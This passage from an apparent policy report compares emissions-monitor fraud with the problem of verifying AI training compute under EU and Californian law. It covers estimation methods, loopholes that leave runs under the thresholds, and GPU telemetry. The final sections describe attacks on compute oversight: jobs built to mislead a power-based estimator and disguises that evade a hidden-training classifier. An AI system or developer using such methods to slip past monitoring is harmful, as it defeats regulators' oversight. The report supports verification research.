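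A power plant in western Massachusetts was emitting more nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, than its permit allowed. An accurate reading would have forced the plant to produce less power or shut down for repairs, losing revenue either way, according to *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Agree to Plead* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2016).

Wood Group led the disclosure to EPA and the state. In their account, prosecutors mention no failed test or suspicious pattern in the data. In just over two years, a plant under Part 75 would normally have been due for at least one RATA, along with the daily and quarterly tests. These may not have been hard to pass, since people who can alter a monitor's readings can often undo the change before a test.

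The owner and the management company pleaded guilty to felony charges in May 2016. Together with Wood Group's successor, they agreed to pay about $8.5 million. Roughly $3 million of that was for a separate deception that investigators also uncovered, in which the management company told the regional grid operator that the plant was available when it was not. Wood Group's successor got a civil settlement instead of criminal charges because of its role in the disclosure. Individuals received much lighter penalties. The plant's operations and maintenance manager received 30 months' probation. The technician, who acted at senior managers' direction according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, received one year.

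Dividing the work among three companies probably helped expose the fraud. Wood Group's staff did the tampering, but the extra revenue went mainly to others, and Wood Group could expect leniency if it came forward. If the owner had run the plant with its own employees, no outside company would have had the same reason to report the fraud. One case can't show how common such fraud is, and with so few field audits, it is hard to know.

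### Checking Chinese plants by satellite

A satellite can check a plant's emissions without using the plant's equipment. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared the CEMS reports of Chinese coal plants with readings from a NASA satellite before and after a stricter limit on sulphur dioxide took effect in July 2014. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most of the country, and to 50 in "key regions", mainly around Beijing and in the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas.

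The researchers collected hourly CEMS data from 256 plants in four provinces. Reported concentrations fell by about 14% after the deadline. To check this, they averaged the satellite readings within 35 kilometres of each plant. Because these averages include pollution from neighbouring sources, they kept only the 35 plants that made up at least half of the power plant capacity within that radius. They then estimated how much the CEMS and satellite readings each changed after the deadline, allowing for the season, the weather, and differences between plants and years.

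| Isolated plants | Change in CEMS readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| All | −36.8 | −18.3 |
| Outside the key regions | −32.5 | −20.8 |
| In the key regions | −50.9 | +0.4 |

These figures are in log points, which are close to percentages for small changes but overstate large falls. A fall of 51 log points is about 40%.

Outside the key regions, the satellite broadly confirmed the plants' reports. It measured a smaller fall than the plants reported, as expected, because other sources in each circle kept emitting. Among plants with at least 70% of the nearby capacity, the reported and measured falls outside the key regions were almost identical, at about 27 log points. The satellite could therefore detect a real reduction, but it detected none in the key regions, where plants reported the largest reduction.

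Karplus and colleagues offer two explanations. Plants in the key regions may have falsified their data or left out bad readings, or they may have shifted production to dirtier, unmonitored units at the same site. In the second case, the overall picture would have been wrong even if every monitor was accurate, much as it would be if an AI developer moved its training to chips without meters.

Some of the evidence points towards misreporting. Plants sometimes had gaps in their data, averaging 19 days, during which they reported that their pollution controls were not working properly. After such a gap, plants in the key regions reported much better compliance than before it, while plants elsewhere reported little change. The penalties for falsifying data had also historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. The researchers checked whether higher emissions from nearby factories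 had cancelled out a real fall, but found no sign of this.

The result for the key regions, however, uses only 190 monthly observations, probably from about seven plants. The satellite estimate's margin of error is consistent with a real fall of up to about 19 log points. If the satellite had detected the same share of the reported reduction as it did elsewhere, it would have shown a fall of about 33 log points. So the discrepancy is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

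Many plants in the key regions also reported breaking the new limit. After the deadline, the share of hours in which they reported meeting it dropped from 100% to around half. Plants that felt free to invent their data would be unlikely to report so many violations. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation was far from universal.

### Chinese enforcement since then

More recent evidence from China mostly concerns private agencies that carry out environmental tests for companies, and it covers much more than smokestacks. Local environmental bureaus did this work until 2015, when the ministry opened it to the market, partly because, as one official put it, the bureaus should not be "both an athlete and a referee". Caixin's *How A Corrupt Testing System Left Pollution Unchecked in China* (2019) reports that competition pushed agencies to cut prices, and that they found it cheaper to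 invent data than to collect it.

The government has responded with harsher penalties. In October 2024, the environment ministry publicised two cases of fabricated documents that had ended in criminal penalties (Yang, 2024, *Agencies warned after data breach*). Those punished included the heads of the agencies and the people responsible for sampling, analysis and approving reports.

The ministry has also changed how it looks for violations. In 2025, inspectors made nearly 40% fewer on-site checks, but the share that found a problem rose by 10 to 25 percentage points, according to Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026). Officials credit satellites, AI and 204,000 remote inspections. Better targeting would have this effect, but inspectors who visit only suspicious sites will find more problems per visit even if they miss more overall. The figures therefore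 do not show whether fraud is becoming rarer.

In September 2026, China's environment minister said that fraud by monitoring agencies was still a serious problem. Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026) describes a new campaign in which agencies must first inspect themselves and list their faults, and the authorities run spot checks to catch those that hide something. A new environmental code, in force since 15 August 2026, explicitly bans interfering with sampling, swapping samples and fabricating records.

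### A pollution market in Surat

Evidence from India comes from a randomised experiment, which makes it easier to tell cause from coincidence. In 2019, the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat started a market in particulate emissions (mainly soot and dust) for factories around the city of Surat. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, who helped design the market, measured its effects in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (2025).

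All 318 plants in the experiment burned coal or similar fuel, and all had to install CEMS. Of these, 162 were randomly assigned to the market, and the other 156 stayed under the existing rules, which limit the concentration of particulates and rely on occasional inspections. The market worked much like the Acid Rain Program, but each permit covered one kilogram and was valid for a single period of four to six weeks. The regulator gave out 80% of the permits for free and auctioned the rest, and a plant's CEMS readings determined how many it needed.

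Each plant paid a deposit in advance. If it was short of permits, the regulator deducted twice the maximum permit price for every kilogram its permits didn't cover. The regulator penalized a couple of plants this way after the first period, which showed the others that it would enforce the rule.

Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the others, and Greenstone and colleagues estimate that trading lowered the cost of controlling a given amount of pollution by 11%. Market plants held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only 66% of plants had met the concentration limit before the market. These percentages measure compliance with different obligations, and a market plant could always comply by buying more permits, because the regulator sold unlimited extra ones at the maximum price.

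In an earlier randomised trial, the same team found that installing CEMS had no effect on emissions by itself. Inspectors could use the readings to decide which plants to visit, but under Indian law only samples taken in person could justify a penalty.

The data were much less complete than in the United States. Power cuts, internet failures and faulty devices caused gaps, and the regulator postponed the start by two weeks to give plants more time to calibrate. It replaced missing readings with values that became more punitive as the gaps grew, much like the American system. Plants in the market therefore reported more of their data than the others, which faced no penalty for missing hours. Reporting improved over time, but the average was still only a little over 85% by the end.

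The regulator's punitive values for these gaps would have exaggerated the emissions of the plants outside the market, so Greenstone and colleagues used more neutral estimates. The range of 20% to 30% reflects different ways of filling the gaps. The first cap was also a guess based on incomplete data. Once the monitors provided better data, the regulator lowered the cap in steps from 280 to 170 tons a month.

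A more serious difficulty is that the same monitors measured the market's effect and determined what each plant had to pay. A plant in the market could save money if its CEMS read low, while a plant outside it had no such reason to cheat. Tampering at some market plants would have looked like a fall in pollution, so the reliability of the estimate depends on how well the regulator controlled the devices.

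### Equipment that recognises a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their official emissions tests for years. In September 2015, EPA accused the company of installing software that recognised when a car was being tested in a laboratory. The pollution controls worked fully during the test but much less on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the difference when they drove some of the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

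The laboratory's instruments were accurate, but the software could recognise the test by its fixed pattern, which ordinary driving never matches. Continuous monitoring partly prevents this because it measures a plant at all hours, so the plant can't save its clean operation for test days. But the tests of the monitor itself are still recognisable, because calibration gas arrives at known concentrations and the RATA crew comes on an agreed date. Checks that use data from ordinary operation, such as the flow-to-load comparison or the comparison with energy statistics, are harder to prepare for.

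Fixed schedules may create similar opportunities in outdoor air monitoring. Some monitors in American towns run only on certain days, and EPA used to publish the dates. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Watchdog Finds Oversight in Agency Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reports that at nearly 36% of these sites, the air was worse on days when the monitors were off. EPA's watchdog suggested that companies might be timing their emissions. It found no evidence of deliberate evasion at any particular site, according to E&E News' *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors*, but it cited an earlier case of a company in Texas that changed its emissions pattern to lower the readings at a nearby monitor.

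### What made the difference

Monitors change how a plant behaves only if the plant has to pay for what they record. Surat is the clearest evidence, since the same kind of device had no effect there until the regulator could charge plants for their recorded emissions. Plants must also be charged for missing readings.

But once readings cost money, owners have a reason to falsify them, and the strength of that reason depends on what happens if they report honestly. In an allowance market, an owner who emits an extra ton can report it and buy one more allowance. Under a fixed limit, an honest report can mean closing the plant for repairs. The owner of Berkshire Power faced that choice, as did the owners of many plants in China's key regions, where the limit was hardest to meet and the penalty for false data was comparatively low. A legal threshold for training compute is closer to a fixed limit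 than to an allowance market, because a developer who crosses it takes on all the duties at once. Severe penalties for false reports would therefore matter more for compute than for plants that can buy allowances.

In each of these cases, the outside evidence came from a source that the company did not fully control and had not prepared for. A contractor exposed the fraud at Berkshire, a satellite cast doubt on the Chinese reports, and a road test led investigators to Volkswagen. Routine tests are still necessary to catch honest errors, which are probably the majority, but they are poor protection against an operator who knows when they will happen.

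These cases also differ in many other ways, including the wealth of the country and the strength of its regulators, so they cannot prove which condition mattered most. Other frauds may also have gone undetected. The American data are good evidence that stack monitors are reliable, and accurate when tested. The evidence that owners don't tamper with them between tests is weaker, because EPA visited only 16 facilities in two and a half years.

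## What do AI developers report about training compute today?

A large power plant sends EPA an hourly record of its emissions every quarter. Under the EU's AI Act, an AI developer sends the European Commission one figure for the training compute of each very large model, with a description of how it reached that figure. No American law now in force appears to require developers to report training compute, although California uses it to decide which developers have other duties.

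### The European Union

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must then assess and reduce the risks the model poses to society. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask for the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and an account of the method, including any approximations.

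The deadline can fall before training ends. Providers set aside chips for a large run well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must track its compute throughout the model's development, in case later training takes the total over 10^25 FLOP.

Providers also have to keep technical documentation, including the compute used in training, for the much larger group of general-purpose models, which the Commission identifies partly by a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can ask to see the documents. Open-source models are exempt unless they belong to the high-risk class, and models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

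Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, have a model recalled from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for false or misleading answers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office has also launched a tool for whistleblowers.

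None of these powers includes a way to measure compute. An evaluation shows what a model can do, but a finished model contains no count of the operations used to train it. Officials who doubted a figure would have to check it against the company's own logs and invoices, much as EPA does in a desk audit, and with few staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. Given how the fraud at Berkshire Power came to light, the whistleblower tool may be the Commission's best chance of catching a false figure.

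Whether an AI provider has to notify the Commission depends on the same compute figure that the Commission would check. If the provider underestimates its compute and ends up below 10^25, it sends no notification, and the Commission may never learn that there was a figure to check. Power plants don't have this problem, because Part 75 covers them based on their fuel and generator size, which are easy to find out.

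### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers large developers with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, according to *California is instituting new compliance obligations*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

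Developers don't have to state in any of these documents how much compute a model took. In practice, each developer calculates for itself whether a model is over the threshold, and nobody has the job of measuring the compute or auditing the calculation. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law.

In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, and many had used far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, these included models that advanced the state of the art. Some of the year's best models may therefore be below the threshold in California's SB 53. However, outsiders cannot check McCandlish's figure, and it is unclear whether it includes everything that SB 53 counts.

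New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it closer to California's. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so developers have no duties under it yet. The state plans a new office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and that office could in principle look into how they calculate compute.

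Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and no federal reporting rule appears to have replaced it. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would override state AI laws. Such a law could remove the state thresholds too, though Steptoe thought the bills unlikely to pass when it wrote its summary.

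### Two ways to estimate the figure

The Commission lets providers use any method of estimating training compute, and describes two. The hardware-based method is the multiplication that outsiders also use:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N chips, each with a top speed of H, run for L seconds at utilisation U, the average share of that speed they achieve. Imagine a run on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. Each chip can do 10^15 FLOP/s and achieves 40% of it. Then

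C = 20,000 × 7.776 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The architecture-based method leaves out the chips and counts the arithmetic that the model requires. For a large language model of the standard type, the approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it processes in training. Each token first goes forward through the model, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The chips then work backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes two operations plus four, hence the 6. If the model in the example has 400 billion parameters and trains on 26 trillion tokens, then

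C ≈ 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 2.6 × 10^13 = 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two results match because the numbers are invented. In a real run, the methods would go wrong in different ways.

Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware method. The company knows how many chips it used and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes their top speed, but the company has to measure or guess utilisation. A wrong guess makes the compute estimate wrong by the same proportion. The table shows the effect on the example if the true utilisation is 40%.

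| Assumed utilisation | Estimated compute | Error, as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7 × 10^25 | 33% |
| 35% | 5.4 × 10^25 | 14% |
| 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | 0% |
| 50% | 7.8 × 10^25 | 20% |

The Commission also had to guess in one of its worked examples, a model with a billion parameters whose developer had published the chip time (370,000 hours) but not the utilisation. It assumed 50% and got 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35%, the answer would have been about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

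Providers may be off by up to 30% of the figure they report, as long as they use their best judgement and document their assumptions. In the invented run, any assumed utilisation from about 31% to 57% would fall within this margin. The Commission allows it because providers may have to estimate compute before training is complete. The margin is three times the usual 10% limit for a stack monitor, and there is no equivalent of the bias adjustment factor to correct estimates that are too low.

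A provider whose training run actually takes 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP could honestly estimate 9.8 × 10^24, which is within the margin, and conclude that it has nothing to notify.

The architecture method doesn't depend on utilisation, but it can go wrong in two other ways. First, D counts a token every time the model processes it. In another of the Commission's examples, a model trains on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. Entering 61 billion instead would make the estimate too low by a factor of 164. Second, the formula assumes a dense model, in which every token uses every parameter. Many large models send each token through only some of their parameters. If the 400-billion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the formula would give ten times the real figure.

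The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in its context, the stretch of text that the model considers at once. The Commission treats this as negligible if the model has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context, which is true of practically every language model. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that it cites uses a much stricter test, based on the model's internal width, which is typically in the thousands, instead of its parameter count, which is typically in the billions. A provider that trains on very long texts could therefore follow the guidelines and still undercount its compute. *Training compute thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and the need for standard methods.

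Providers have to use only one method, but asking for both would give the Commission a basic consistency check. Suppose the company in the example declared 2 × 10^25 FLOP and also disclosed its chips and dates. At full speed, those chips could have performed 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so the declared figure implies 13% utilisation. That would be surprisingly low for an expensive training run, and an official could ask why. The check resembles the flow-to-load comparison at a power plant, except that the company supplies every number, whereas the plant's electrical output comes from a meter that serves another purpose.

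### Which operations count

Chips usually execute more operations than either method is meant to count, because they recalculate results from the forward pass to save memory. If they repeat the whole forward pass, each token requires eight operations per parameter instead of six, so a run with a declared compute of 10^25 FLOP involves 1.33 × 10^25 hardware operations.

Crashes can push the ratio higher. Large runs sometimes crash, and the operator has to go back to the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work done since. If the chips had to redo an eighth of the run, on top of repeating every forward pass, the total would reach 1.5 × 10^25. The Commission excludes recomputation done to save memory. It doesn't mention steps lost in a crash, but these arguably don't count either, because they contribute nothing to the finished model. The provider could therefore still declare 10^25.

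Recomputation also makes "utilisation" ambiguous. Engineers may count only the operations the model needs, or everything the chip executes. If the chips in the example repeated every forward pass, utilisation would be 40% by the first measure and 53% by the second. A provider that used the second figure in the hardware formula would report 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6.2 × 10^25.

SB 53 does not mention recomputation. A run that needed 8 × 10^25 operations but repeated every forward pass would execute about 1.07 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold only if the repeated operations count.

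Training continues after pretraining, the first long run. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts many tasks and the developer's software rewards the better attempts. Compute from the original run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes counts toward California's threshold, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but it lists several exceptions.

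| Counts towards the EU total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly updates the model | Recomputation to save memory |
| Generating private synthetic data for training, including samples the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters go into this one | Training a "parent" model that this one learns to imitate |
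| | Training separate models that score this one's answers |
| | Safety tests, other evaluations, and experiments that only taught the researchers something |

The exception for parent models looks like a loophole. A company could use 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, then use its answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even counting the compute needed to generate those answers, the smaller model might stay below the threshold while gaining much of the large one's ability. The large model would not necessarily be exempt, however. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may still cover models a company never releases publicly.

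Because of these exceptions, a verifier needs to know the purpose of each job as well as its size. Two jobs could run identical operations on identical chips, but only one would count if the other was a failed experiment.

### What compute stands in for

Sulphur dioxide damages lungs and forms acid rain whichever plant it comes from, but arithmetic operations do no such harm and serve only as a proxy for what a model can do. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* more cautiously describes the size of a pretraining run as "sometimes a proxy for risk", and adds that future agreements may have to focus on later training or on running finished models.

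The EPA also accepts a proxy, the sulphur content of oil and gas, which has a chemically fixed ratio to the sulphur dioxide emitted. Compute is a proxy for capability, but the ratio between them changes whenever someone finds a better way to train models.

A fixed threshold can therefore cover ordinary models while missing very capable ones. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were about to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. If McCandlish is right, efficient training has also kept some very capable models under California's 10^26 threshold. Raising the EU threshold to cover fewer ordinary models would also miss more of these efficient ones.

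For this reason, the AI Act allows exceptions to its compute threshold. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the high-risk class. The Acid Rain Program has no equivalent to either provision, and a plant cannot argue that its emissions were harmless.

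All this limits how accurate the measurements need to be. If a sensible threshold could be anywhere between half and twice the present one, measuring a run's compute to within 1% adds little. Preventing a company from hiding half of its compute would be much more useful.

### Perplexity as an alternative

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Then

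perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

If a model gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, the same as if it picked at random from eight options. Lower perplexity is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, which developers already track during pretraining.

Pachocki published the trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss since GPT-3.5, a 2022 model. He suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards before each step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

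The case for perplexity over compute is that perplexity captures gains in efficiency. If a company finds a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, the compute figure halves but the perplexity stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI models, who considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

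Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Companies can change the number by altering how they train the model or format the test. A limit on loss would also encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier.

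The figures below for four OpenAI models show the first drawback. They come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply. The capability score combines results from many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores well below o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140.

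In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect for models that anyone can download. Among those trained to reason at length, capability at a given perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds elsewhere, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would hold exactly, because companies under a cap would put more effort into methods the cap doesn't restrict.

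Compute reflects training after pretraining better than perplexity does, since both the EU and California include that training in their compute totals. It is still only a partial measure, because a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add more capability than a FLOP of pretraining. Anthropic intends to track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

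Perplexity would be easier to check than training compute in one way, because a verifier could run the finished model on a text of its own choosing and would not need records of a run that lasted months. The text would serve roughly the same purpose as calibration gas. At present each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. A common test could make the levels comparable, but a company near a limit would have a reason to submit a weaker version of its model, and it is easy to make a model predict text badly. The verifier could also test the model only after training, whereas the AI Act calls for a compute estimate before the main training run begins.

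## Can chips report their own computation reliably?

AI chips already record how busy they are, how fast they run and how much power they draw. If the operator is honest, a verifier can use these readings to estimate how many operations the chips performed, and for large jobs the error is often around 10%. But the readings pass through the operator's computers, where the operator can change them, and current chips offer only partial protection against that.

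### What a chip records

Most large AI models train on graphics processing units (GPUs), many of them made by Nvidia. The Nvidia Management Library (NVML) reports a GPU's power draw, temperature, clock speeds and memory use, as well as the traffic between the GPU and its host, the ordinary computer that sends it work. Another Nvidia tool, Data Center GPU Manager, adds finer readings, such as what fraction of the time the circuits that multiply matrices are active. AMD has similar software for its GPUs.

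Each reading starts at a sensor or counter on the chip. Firmware, the software built into the chip, passes it to a driver on the host. A monitoring program collects it from the driver and writes it to a log. Everything from the driver onwards runs on a machine the operator controls.

One of these readings, "GPU utilisation", is a poor guide to how much work a GPU does. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) explains that it is the percentage of time when at least one task is active on the GPU, so a GPU can look busy while using a tiny part of its arithmetic capacity. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) compared the reading with actual arithmetic in almost 3,000 training runs on six GPU models. When the GPUs processed one text at a time, they achieved about 1% of their top speed or less, yet the Nvidia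 models reported 40% to 55% utilisation. An AMD MI210 reported 100% however many texts it processed at once. A developer who used this reading as the share of top speed in the hardware formula could overestimate its compute many times over.

### Counting operations

Nearly all the arithmetic in training takes place in tensor cores, the GPU's matrix-multiplying circuits. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, work at Nvidia and estimate the share of top speed from two readings:

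share of top speed = share of cycles with tensor cores active × clock speed / maximum clock speed

The second factor is necessary because a GPU slows its clock to limit heat and power. Suppose the tensor cores of an H100, a common Nvidia training chip, are active in 45% of cycles and the clock runs at 1,600 megahertz out of a maximum of 1,830. The chip then achieves 39% of its top speed. For 16-bit numbers, the top speed is 989 trillion FLOP/s, so 20,000 such chips would perform about 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

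This calculation depends on the number format, which the readings don't show. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but the activity counter records only that the tensor cores were busy. If the run in the example used 8-bit numbers, the same readings would correspond to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold instead of below it. Many runs mix several formats, so a verifier would have to know how much of the work used each.

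Pedersen and colleagues tested the formula on 500 random matrix multiplications in each format. On the H100, the average error was between 1.6 and 3.5 percentage points, mostly because the chip does some useless arithmetic. It divides each matrix into tiles of a fixed size, fills any incomplete tiles with zeros, and multiplies the zeros too. With tiles 256 columns wide, for example, a matrix of 4,100 columns takes up 17 tiles, or 4,352 columns, which adds 6% to the work. Correcting for this padding reduced the average error to half a percentage point or less. The correction requires a profiler, a tool that records each step of a program and slows it down too much for constant use.

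The formula matched less closely on real training jobs. Across 608 jobs on H100s, it differed from the figures that training software reported by an average of 6.2 percentage points, which is a lot when the average job ran at only 25% of top speed. The gap was smaller for larger jobs. In each group of jobs with 768 GPUs or more, it averaged between 2% and 12% of the reported figure. That is close to the usual 10% limit for a stack monitor and well inside the 30% margin that the European Commission allows.

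Some of the largest gaps came from mistakes in the training software. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% of top speed, while the formula gave 26%. The software had calculated the operation count as if part of the model were four times wider than it was, which roughly tripled the count. After the team fixed this, the reported figure fell to 18%. A developer who used the architecture-based method could easily make the same mistake in a declaration to the Commission, and a hardware reading would give someone a reason to look for it.

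In another job, the software reported 26% and the hardware formula gave 34%. The software had left out the forward passes that the chips repeated to save memory, and counting them raised its figure to 33%. The hardware reading was right about what the chips executed, but the EU total excludes these repeats, so a regulator who relied on the hardware reading alone would have overstated the declarable compute by about 30%.

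These are the best published figures for counting operations on large systems, but Nvidia made the chips and the counters and ran the tests. A smokestack monitor's readings have to agree with measurements taken by an outside crew.

### Estimating operations from power

Power readings are another way to estimate a GPU's work, since arithmetic uses energy. NVML gives the power averaged over one second and, on GPUs that support it, a running total of energy used, according to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026).

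Both the power sensors and the way they take samples introduce error. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Nvidia's standard tool samples only about a quarter of the running time on recent GPUs. Much of the resulting error should average out over a run of several weeks, but a sensor that constantly reads low is a bigger problem. ESAIL, an energy-efficiency laboratory at Heidelberg University, compared the built-in reading of an AMD consumer card with that of a meter on the card's power supply. The built-in reading was about 20 watts too low, partly because the sensor leaves out losses elsewhere on the card. The two energy totals differed by 11.7% for one model and 15.9% for another.

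A verifier can correct for a constant error. Enskat and Wiesner found that the built-in power readings on two Nvidia cards rose and fell almost exactly in line with an external meter. But a small percentage error in the power reading causes a larger one in the estimated operation count, because a GPU draws a lot of power even when it does little arithmetic. The A100, an older Nvidia training chip, averaged 189 watts at 0.4% of its top speed and 307 watts at 28%. By Enskat and Wiesner's formula for this chip, each extra percentage point of top speed takes about 4.5 watts. If the sensor is wrong by 5% at 307 watts, the estimate is off by 3.4 percentage points, or 12% of the operations.

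In 2026, a researcher tried to estimate training FLOP from such readings without seeing the training code. The basic calculation was

operations = (energy used above idle − fixed overhead) / energy per operation.

Some versions also subtracted the energy used to move data. The researcher fitted the constants to jobs with known operation counts, then tested the formula on other jobs. The first experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for hobbyists and robots. The second ran 88 model designs on two V100s, which were leading training chips in the late 2010s.

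| Hardware | Readings | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | Power and memory activity | 4.5% (mean) |
| Two V100s | Power, memory activity and traffic between the GPUs | 15.1% (median) |
| Two V100s | Power only | 12.9% (median) |
| Two V100s | All three, interpreted by a small neural network | 10.4% (median) |
| Two V100s, with jobs designed to mislead the estimator | All three | About 25% (median) |

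The extra readings made the simple formula worse, which suggests that power carries most of the useful information. The worst estimate for a misleading job was 41% too low. That error would make a run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP look like 8.9 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold. The same person designed the estimator and the attacks on it, and a determined company might find more effective ones. Both experiments were far smaller than a real training cluster.

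### Recognising training

A verifier also has to know what the operations were for, because the same GPUs may train a model one week and answer users' questions the next.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to detect hidden training. It uses nine NVML readings, taken once a second, and has no access to the AI model or its data. They collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The runs included training, running finished models, and other work such as scientific simulation and video processing.

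The classifier distinguished training from other work 98.2% of the time. It also worked on GPU models missing from its training examples, with at least 99.8% accuracy on each. However, it wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. In a data centre where 10,000 GPUs only served users, that would mean about 300 false alarms at any moment. A verifier could raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more real training.

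Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds disguising training as something else and improving the classifier in response. The classifier was right 95% of the time on average against most kinds of disguise it had not seen before, and it caught nearly all disguised training that used several GPUs. When the person designing a new disguise knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, it recognised only 43% to 87% of the training. After learning from examples of a disguise, it recognised all of them, but a real evader would not supply examples.

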